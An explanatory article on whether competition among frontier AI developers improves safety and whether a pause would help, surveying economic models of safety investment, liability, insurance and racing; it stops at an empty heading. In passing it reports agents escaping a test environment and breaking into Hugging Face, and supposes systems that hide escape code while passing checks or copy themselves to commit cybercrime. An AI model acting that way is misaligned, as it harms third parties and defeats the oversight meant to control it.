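# Does Market Competition Make Advanced AI Safer, and Would a Pause Help?

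## What the dispute is about

People who study the artificial intelligence (AI) industry disagree about how competition for customers affects safety. Some think that buyers avoid AI systems that misbehave, so competition pushes every seller towards safer products. Others think that competition makes companies cut corners, especially on dangers that buyers never see. This disagreement contributes to another, over whether companies or governments should pause the development of more capable systems.

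Both disputes mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Alignment is also central to both disputes. It means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking.

The argument became a public quarrel in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that it did not need to.

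### The market argument

Zuckerberg put the case for markets in a single sentence on 15 September. People will not want to use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that ignore what they ask for, he wrote, "so labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported the post. To get from there to the conclusion that a pause would do harm takes more premises than Zuckerberg stated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

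1. An AI system that misbehaves loses customers to one that behaves.
2. AI companies therefore pay for alignment work, because it brings in sales.
3. The work that pays today carries over to more capable systems, including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.
4. A pause would weaken the incentive to do the work.

The claims about customers and spending have some support. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes a stronger claim from Zuckerberg: "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He also expected the courts to help, since a company whose system causes harm faces liability, and he offered Meta's own conduct as evidence. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects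 industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta held back its Muse model for several months for safety and security work, without asking rivals to do the same. Meta presumably lost something by waiting. But the account is Zuckerberg's own, and few critics of the market argument would deny that a company may hold back a consumer product until it works properly.

Most of the disagreement is about whether safety methods that companies adopt for commercial reasons will carry over to advanced AI. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* gives the best example for the view that competition helps. Almost every leading developer uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a close variant, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate well. The essay treats this as a clearly imperfect alignment method that companies adopted because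 it made their products better.

Yann LeCun, for years the head of AI research at Meta, has defended a stronger version of the same thought. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun compared a world-conquering robot to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes, and said that building one would take many stupid mistakes and no regard for safety. If that is right, a dangerous AI is just a very bad product. In a later Twitter exchange, preserved in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun held that at worst developers would find no good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. One reader replied that the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. That seems the right point to question, because LeCun's assurance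 depends on developers recognising an unsafe system before they deploy it and then giving up the revenue.

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, the writer and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner bases the argument on pressure from institutions rather than customers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He doubts that anyone would let a company deploy a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, because boards, regulators, the press and the national security services would all object. The ability to align AGI could therefore well be the "binding constraint" on deploying it. Even if this barrier arose in only half of possible futures, he adds, alignment would still be enormously valuable commercially.

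Aschenbrenner does not accept that current techniques will easily carry over to more advanced AI. They rely on human supervision, and nobody can supervise a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Companies would need new methods, and they would develop them because they expected the public to refuse. Whether the public would refuse is a forecast, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Several heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace, while President Trump has rejected one.

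A reader named Akash, commenting on the copy of *Want to win the AGI race?* on the online forum LessWrong, accepted many of the essay's points but resisted its message. He wrote that companies must solve some safety problems to sell anything, but the market gives them no reason to solve others. A developer who works only on the profitable problems may end up with systems that merely appear safe.

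As for the harm a pause would do, the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), gives the most careful statement. He thinks it fortunate that several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a monopolist, because this provides "realistic checks and balances through competition for talent" and because companies must create value for consumers to justify their market share. He cites child safety and energy use as matters on which companies have already raced to avoid harm. Stop the industry now, he argues, and whatever regroups later may answer less to what consumers want. Leicht calls private leadership a double-edged sword, and he expects policy to have to repair "safety-relevant market failures". His claim is only that the present arrangement beats the likely replacements. (The researcher Nora Belrose has opposed a pause on other grounds, to do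 with how alignment research makes progress.)

### The counterargument

The opposing case has the same form:

1. Buyers notice only some of an AI system's failures.
2. People who are not buyers bear much of the harm from the rest.
3. A company therefore earns less by preventing such harm than society would gain.
4. A well-meaning company that slows down to prevent it anyway loses ground to rivals that do not.

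The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of this. It is a review of the evidence, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, and it recommends no particular policy. Where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, it says, "there are fewer incentives for private actors to invest in safety measures". Its example is an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without consent. The user gets the images and the seller gets paid, but the harm falls on a victim who had no part in the transaction. Such a system may still be perfectly aligned with its user in Zuckerberg's sense.

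Bengio and colleagues do not share Zuckerberg's confidence in liability either. A victim can sue, but it is hard to trace the harm to a particular design choice when companies keep information about their risk management private. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing law is adequate.

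The last premise is that competition can put a company at a disadvantage for acting on good intentions. Making a system safer usually means giving up some performance, time or money, which researchers call the alignment tax. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* imagines OpenAI giving its next model six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed. OpenAI may lose its lead because of this delay, even if all three companies would prefer that everyone test for longer. The newspaper concludes that common rules would remove the disadvantage.

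When Google and Meta had no public rival to ChatGPT, LeCun wrote that established companies have "less to gain and more to lose" than start-ups from releasing flawed demonstrations. His explanation fits the market argument that reputation makes large firms careful. But reputation held them back only while no rival was profiting from taking more risk. Within a year, according to Fast Company Middle East, ChatGPT's success had set off a race among the once-cautious companies, and Meta had released its Llama 2 model.

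### Three kinds of safety

Much of the dispute arises because people use "safety" to mean different things. Customer-visible safety is freedom from failures that the paying user suffers and can notice, such as false answers or deleted files. Third-party harm is harm to people who neither buy nor sell the system, which economists call an externality. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster too large for any company to compensate for, such as humans losing control of AI.

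One everyday failure is a chatbot giving someone unsafe advice about a medicine, which makes them ill. The customer then has a reason to complain or switch, and may sue. The company can find the fault, correct it and see whether complaints fall. The market argument looks good here, but it depends on the customer noticing the fault. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. If buyers enjoy warmth and cannot check the medical advice, they may choose the worse product.

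Harm to third parties looks different from harm to customers. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face was an outsider to the test, whatever other dealings it had with OpenAI, and the harm did not come from anything a customer had bought. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos says the episode raises basic questions of accountability and redress, and argues that companies which profit from their products should not be the only judges of the risks.

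In a catastrophic failure, an AI system could write software for its own developer and pass every check while hiding in the code what it needs to escape human control. Customers would see an excellent product until the system acted, so they could not punish the failure in advance, and afterwards there might be no market in which to punish it. Researchers describe such risks with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of ten years without disaster is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Buyers would therefore most likely see a clean record for a decade and learn little from it.

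Liability also weakens, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is at most 1% of their company, or $10 billion. If a $20 billion precaution removed the risk, society would gain far more than the precaution cost, but the shareholders would lose money on it. Some owners would pay for it anyway, since the damage could harm them too, but they would be acting out of fear or conscience rather than in response to customers.

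### Two kinds of competition

Product competition is rivalry for customers among sellers of existing AI products. A race for a prize is rivalry to reach a capability first, where the first company to reach it gains much more than the rest. A company that spends three months on repairs during product competition loses some sales and may win them back with a better product. If it takes that time during a race, it can lose nearly all of the gains to a rival that reaches the capability first.

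The frontier developers appear to be competing for customers and racing to build more capable AI at the same time. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are preparing to sell shares to the public, must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Zuckerberg draws a similar distinction when he says that Meta directs most of its computing power to serving people, in contrast to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI.

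Customers have the least influence over that second kind of work. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. A developer doesn't have to satisfy outside buyers with a model it keeps for internal research. Aschenbrenner's constraint on deployment would not obviously apply to such a model either.

### What people mean by a pause

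In a unilateral pause, one company stops some or all work on more capable models while its rivals remain free to continue. A conditional pause continues only if others join or another stated condition is met. A coordinated pause binds all frontier developers, by agreement or by law. Amodei asks for a milder measure, pacing, which need not involve stopping. It slows capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*).

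Who disagrees with whom depends partly on these differences. Zuckerberg accepts that a single company may pause over a safety concern but objects to an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). His own example, Meta's delay of a release, does not quite fit either description. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) distinguishes slowing development from slowing deployment. It compares AI with new drugs, which laboratories keep inventing while regulators control what reaches pharmacies. A similar rule for AI would not restrict the race inside the laboratories.

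The definitions also matter for the market argument's last premise, which may be true of some pauses but not others. A halt to training more capable models would leave companies free to compete over the models they already have, and they might compete harder on reliability if they could no longer compete on raw capability. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Amodei's remark that even under a complete freeze, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. But a pause that scared off investors could shrink safety budgets along with all other spending.

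### Two separate questions

Some people who distrust the market still oppose a pause. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that companies can reduce the risk of disaster only by taking costly steps, such as closer monitoring during training, and that they can take these steps only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. On this view, fierce competition is bad for safety. Yet Decker opposes a pause by the leading companies, because the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would then take greater risks. Leicht also acknowledges a market failure but opposes a pause.

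Someone who trusts the market could still want a coordinated pause. They could accept that customers pay for alignment, and even that the work carries over to superintelligence, but think that capabilities are improving faster than the work gets done. The case for pacing depends on how quickly the market incentive produces alignment work, and Zuckerberg's sentence is only about whether the incentive favors that work.

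## Economic models in which competition raises safety spending

Under some conditions, economic models support parts of the market argument. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company trains a language model and several others build competing products on it. The product companies spend more on safety than they would if they could all agree to spend less, but the company that trains the language model may spend too little. Zuckerberg was writing about companies that train models, so the result supports his argument less than it first seems to.

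### One provider and several firms

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that all rent the same model from one provider for their customer-service chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it occasionally misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses some reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

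The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Everyone maximises profit and foresees how the others will respond. The provider and the agency negotiate by taking turns making offers. They end up splitting what the agency gains from having the model, and the provider's share depends on its bargaining power. Tsoy measures this gain against what the agency would earn without the model while its rivals kept it.

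An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety data used to train the chatbot, and a is the accident cost that would remain even with perfect training. The extra cost when there is hardly any safety data is b, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. Tsoy takes the shape of the formula from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between the amount of training data and a model's error rate. If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the cost is 0.5 with one unit of data, 0.4 with four units and 0.35 with sixteen.

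The n in the formula combines the agency's data with the provider's. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to travel. At one plausible discount, 100 examples from the provider are as useful as 10 from the agency.

### Why competing firms spend more than suits them

The last step, where the agencies choose how much to sell, is a standard economic model known as Cournot competition. If there are m firms, Tsoy's lemma for this step gives the sales of firm i as

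q_i = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2))c_i + γ × (the sum of its rivals' costs)] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

Substitutability, γ, is near 0 when customers treat the products as unrelated and near 1 when they treat them as almost identical. Each firm's profit before safety spending is market size times the square of q_i.

Take two agencies with substitutability 0.5 and a market of size 1. The formula shrinks to (1.5 − 2 × own cost + 0.5 × rival's cost) / 3.75. If both agencies have costs of 0.5, each sells 0.2 and earns 0.040. Now let one or both of them cut costs to 0.4 through safety work:

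| | One agency earns | Its rival earns | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts its cost | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Only the first cuts its cost | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.099 |
| Both cut their costs | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.115 |

An agency that makes the cut alone gains 0.024, while its rival loses 0.005. Part of that gain comes at the rival's expense, because customers move to the agency that can now charge less. The agency has no reason to subtract its rival's loss when it decides whether the safety work is worth the money, although someone who owned both agencies would.

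Suppose the safety work costs an agency 0.020. Doing it raises the agency's earnings by 0.024 if its rival does nothing and by 0.023 if the rival has already done it, so the agency gains either way. Both agencies therefore do the work, and each ends up with 0.038 after paying for it, less than the 0.040 it would have kept if they had agreed to leave their chatbots as they were.

Such an agreement would have hurt customers. When both agencies do the work, the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and customers gain 0.026 by the model's measure, while the agencies together lose 0.005. The spending is excessive only if the goal is to maximize the agencies' joint profit. With substitutability at 0.5, firms spend more than would be best for firms and customers combined only when at least eight firms compete.

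A small improvement returns a third more to the agency that makes it than to the two agencies combined. When β is 0.5, this leads each agency to aim for about 21% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

Adding competitors does not necessarily make each product safer. When there are more firms, each sells less, so it has fewer accidents to prevent and less to gain from safety data. Going from two firms to ten, with the same substitutability and the same β, cuts each firm's target amount of safety data by about 42%. With two firms, the target falls as their products become more similar, until substitutability reaches two-thirds, and then rises. Tsoy finds that rivals in a given market spend more on safety than a cartel in the same market would choose to, which is a narrower claim than that more competition means more safety.

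### Why the provider may spend too little

Safety training by the provider benefits every agency, so it should be an efficient way to prevent accidents that all the chatbots are prone to. But the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an extra round of training would cost the provider 6 and save each of two agencies 5. The training is worth doing because it saves 10 in total, but if the provider can capture only half of that through higher fees, it earns 5 and loses 1.

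The agencies would pay more to get the training done, but the provider has to choose its training before negotiations start. Each agency then bargains only over its own fee, and the agencies cannot jointly commit to rewarding the provider afterwards.

The provider may collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This happens when it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, the agencies also do some training themselves, and the discount on its data is the one above, where 100 examples have the effect of 10.

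When the provider does too little training, agencies that train for themselves make up the difference, because they aim for a certain total amount of training. This wastes money, since several agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The provider's shortfall makes the chatbots less safe only if the best level of provider training would, by itself, have exceeded the agencies' target.

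Other forces lead the provider to spend more. Its return grows with the number of agencies it serves, and if it serves enough of them, it may do so much training that the agencies do none. Competition among the agencies also raises the provider's return, because an agency without a good model loses sales to rivals and will pay more to avoid that. In the example with two agencies and a subscription fee, a provider that did all the training would spend too little for the industry's good if it could capture less than three-quarters of the gains, and too much if it could capture more. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

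### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator could require every finished chatbot to meet a minimum level of safety. The rule has no effect if the agencies already exceed that minimum. A minimum above their current level makes them do more safety work, and in Tsoy's model the provider never responds by doing less.

A minimum standard for the provider's model affects safety less directly. When the provider does more training, agencies that also train for themselves do less, so the chatbots become safer only once the required training exceeds the agencies' own target. Up to that point, the rule shifts training from the agencies to the provider, which may do it more cheaply. If either kind of standard is too strict, agencies may stop using the model, or the provider may leave the market.

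Subsidising the provider's training also won't make the chatbots safer if the agencies cut back their own. A regulator who wants safer chatbots should therefore subsidise the agencies if they do some of the training, and the provider if it does all of it. Even when the agencies do some training, a subsidy to the provider may correct the bargaining problem, and the government could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Fines for accidents need no public money. They increase safety spending by raising b, the cost of accidents to the agency, but they also reduce profits and may slow adoption.

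Tsoy assumes that the regulator can enforce the rules perfectly. The finding that a weak standard does no harm also depends on the details of the model. Tsoy acknowledges that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, using an earlier model with one provider and one firm, found that weak regulation can lower safety. Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier model uses a simpler cost formula and does not represent competition and bargaining directly.

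### What changes when several companies train models

The main model has only one provider, which makes it an odd test of a claim about competition between AI labs. An appendix sketches a version with several providers. In that version, an agency could lower the fee it pays by threatening to switch, but the amount of safety training would stay the same.

That result is unfavorable to the market argument, but the sketch is a weak test of it. In its simplest version, the sketch matches agencies with providers at random, so a provider cannot win customers by being safer. Zuckerberg claims that labs do win customers by being safer, and a model that allowed for this might well support him.

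The appendix also covers agencies that use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Total safety work is generally lower in this case because no provider is training the model on behalf of all the agencies.

In another respect, the main model understates the market's incentives for safety. Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them. Real developers have reputations to protect, and Anthropic's seems to have helped it win business customers.

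The more serious limit is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The cost formula describes lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer as a developer adds data. It would poorly describe an AI system that behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a chance to escape human control. Tsoy also assumes that the technology does not let one firm drive its competitors out of the market. This leaves out races for a prize, which other economists have modelled separately.

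### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

The cost formula does not directly include harm to third parties. If a travel agency's chatbot invents an accusation against a hotel that has never dealt with the agency, b does not increase unless customers leave or somebody sues.

Liability could correct this. If the hotel can make the agency pay for the damage, the agency has the same kind of reason to prevent it as it has to prevent other accidents. The product's price will also include some of the cost.

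Which company the law holds responsible may matter surprisingly little. Tsoy considers a version in which the provider is liable too. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety spending does not change. If the law adds liability for harm that nobody paid for before, safety spending rises when training can prevent the harm. When training mostly can't prevent it, the liability acts more like a tax, which reduces sales and can even reduce safety spending.

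This supports Zuckerberg's remark that the courts would help, at least for harm that victims can detect, trace and prove. But it assumes that the companies can pay the damages.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. People in that position take too little care, and Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that they also engage in the dangerous activity too often. Shavell's model is about individuals, but he thinks many of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

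Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in assets, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing $15 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $150 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. A precaution that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $75 million a year. It would save the start-up only $5 million a year, so the start-up would not take it.

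The legal rule affects which companies would find the precaution worthwhile. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court expects. If the court expected this precaution, a company that took it would avoid liability completely under negligence, but would only halve its chance of having to pay under strict liability. The precaution would therefore be worthwhile for any company with more than $5 billion in assets under negligence, compared with $10 billion under strict liability, and the start-up has too little for either.

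Compulsory insurance could do better. If the start-up has to insure against the whole $15 billion, an insurer that just covers its expected costs will charge about $150 million a year. If the insurer can see that the start-up has taken the precaution, it will halve the premium. The start-up then saves $75 million by spending $50 million, so it takes the precaution. The government would have to make the insurance compulsory, because the start-up would not choose to pay $150 million for protection against an expected loss of $10 million.

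This all depends on whether the insurer can see what the start-up is doing. If it can't, it charges the same premium with or without the precaution, and the start-up loses even its original $5 million incentive to be careful. Shavell concludes more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens the incentive when they cannot. It may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A product worth more to the public than the harm it risked might disappear because its maker could not afford the premium.

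### Whether insurers can do the job

Insurance therefore helps only if insurers can distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones. *Operational Agency (2026)* suggests they could, and proposes documenting an AI system's goals, predictions and safety design in a form that insurers could audit. It cites the precedent of cyber insurance, which began with broad, expensive policies and later developed specialised ones that require and reward particular security measures.

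Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that liability insurers can reduce what they pay out either by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them, as cyber insurers have sometimes done. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less room for legal disputes over blame. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insurance for AI, but the article discusses at length cases where insurance failed.

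Studies that Trout reviews suggest that insurance has reduced harm from rare, large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. The benefit has been weak for small, frequent pollution, where insured firms have sometimes become less careful. One likely reason for the difference is that insurers pay more attention when a single accident could cost them a lot.

Trout also thinks that customers already give developers much of the incentive they need to prevent ordinary accidents with AI products. A developer that eliminated hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Insurance can add more when the damage is very large and the victims are third parties. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. About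 seven months after Trout wrote that, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Insurers avoid many of the largest risks. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover the AI failures that have been common so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Almost all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for a single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

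Even a willing insurer could probably cover one company for only about $20 billion, a limit Trout bases on the largest commercial policies held by businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid a $20 billion claim themselves, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose survival would have depended on whether investors supplied more money. Both are now several times larger, so they would survive such a claim more easily.

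Trout says he was surprised to conclude from this that other pressures, including the race for market share and the fear of running out of money, matter at least as much as AI developers' inability to pay for accidents. In two papers from 2024, he had treated that inability as the main reason developers would take too little care. A start-up that expects to lose to its rivals and fail long before a catastrophe could bankrupt it has even less reason to spend on preventing one than its limited assets would suggest. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

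### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

For the largest disasters, the companies' finances hardly matter. The previous section imagined a company worth $1 trillion that risked causing $100 trillion of damage. On Trout's estimate, the most insurance it could buy would cover 0.02% of that damage, raising the amount available to victims from 1% of the damage to 1.02%. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim.

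One response is to use insurance for smaller catastrophes and hope that the precautions also reduce the risk of larger ones. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic losses up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability. In the 2025 article, Trout adds that the best insurer would probably be a mutual, a company owned by the developers it insures. It would lose money whenever any of them caused a disaster, and would have no stake in which one won the most customers. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too.

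This seems promising for accidents that resemble one another at different scales. Better security against an AI system that steals a few thousand passwords may also help against one that attacks a power grid. It is less clear that insurers would learn to prevent a failure that gives no warning. Trout finds that insurers have priced risks fairly well when they were aware of the gaps in their knowledge, as with nuclear accidents, and badly when the danger had not occurred to them. They did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long closures of businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, though Trout adds that governments and markets did not either.

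The other response is to charge developers before a disaster happens. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments charge each developer a compulsory fee based on the risk it creates, and promise to cover the losses in return. That promise would be worth little in a disaster that no government could compensate, but the fee would still work as a tax on risk. A developer could lower its fee by making its systems safer, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety research. Because the developer would pay in advance, it would have a financial reason to prevent a disaster even if it could not survive one or pay for the damage.

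The fee is hard to set. For a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, a 1% annual risk implies a fee of $1 trillion a year, while a 0.01% risk implies $10 billion. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least that much. Trout proposes surveying both experts and developers, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Nobody has shown that this would produce accurate estimates for a disaster that has never happened. Governments have also done badly at pricing simpler risks. By Trout's own account, the American flood insurance programme has struggled to set its prices, and the federal schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism made no attempt to match their charges to the risk.

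## Economic models in which a race lowers safety

Unlike Tsoy, some economists model races for a prize. They usually find that competition makes companies less careful, because the time and money spent on safety could have helped them win. The models differ on how far companies would go before they stopped.

### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the team's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with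 a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.9 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If two teams both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But the cut also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by 5 points.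 The team gains nothing overall, so both teams choose complete safety.

With five teams, the same cut still adds about 5 points to a team's chance of winning. The team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk offsets just 2 of those points. Every team therefore keeps cutting safety until it reaches 0.4, where winning is worth so little that a further cut no longer benefits the team. The winner then causes a disaster 60% of the time. In general, safety in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams.

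The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when a race is close. If everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, because even a rival that dropped all its precautions could then only draw level. A leader with a lead of 0.05 can take almost no precautions without risking being overtaken.

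In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now publish test results for each new model, so the last column probably describes them better. But the finding about knowledge may not hold in general. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by two of its authors in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees winning.

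Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it slightly when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The most questionable assumption in the example is an enmity of 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few people would think so if the disaster would kill them too. Halving enmity cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%, so the risk depends a good deal on how much the leaders of AI companies would dislike losing to each other.

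### When every company would prefer to slow down

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no customers, and no court or regulator can punish them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) add these pressures in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company that sells a dangerous product may lose sales and reputation, face lawsuits, and provoke burdensome regulation. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add that people in AI companies want to avoid harm for its own sake.

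They expect the commercial and legal incentives for safety to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't inspect aviation software, and waiting for accidents to reveal its faults is a poor method when an accident may be irreversible. The developer may not know how risky its system is either. And if one company suddenly moved far ahead of the rest, its lead could be so valuable that it would hardly need to care what customers thought.

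A race adds a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by hurrying. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Each company earns more by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 4 instead of 10.

Now suppose that customers, courts and regulators together take 3 from any company that hurries. A company that hurries alone then earns 9, and if both hurry, they earn 1 each. A company does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful too. With a penalty above 4, it would be careful whatever it expected its rival to do.

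So the incentives in Zuckerberg's argument can offset a race if they are strong enough, and if they are a little too weak, trust can make up the difference. Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers have made carelessness expensive enough that drug companies generally don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

Companies that compete repeatedly have another reason to be careful, since each can reward or punish the other's earlier behaviour. If AI advanced very quickly, though, only one round of competition might matter.

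### Cheaper computing

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when the main ingredient of AI research, computing power, becomes cheaper. Each company in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety:

performance = B × (computing used for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing used for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance. The parameter θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A and B are constants.

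When the companies are alike, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and a company responds to lower prices by doubling its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% (odds of 4) to 74% (odds of about 2.8). If θ is 0.5, the chance rises from 80% to 83% (odds of about 4.8). Jensen and colleagues checked the rule numerically for many parameter values but did not prove it.

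The market argument amounts to a claim that θ is low. Jensen and colleagues say θ could even be negative where buyers count safety as part of performance, as they do with driverless cars. As evidence that safety might keep up, they cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. That evidence is about how chatbots answer people. For catastrophic risk, Aschenbrenner's example of code too complicated for anyone to check suggests a much higher θ, since supervision becomes harder as the system improves.

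### The number of companies

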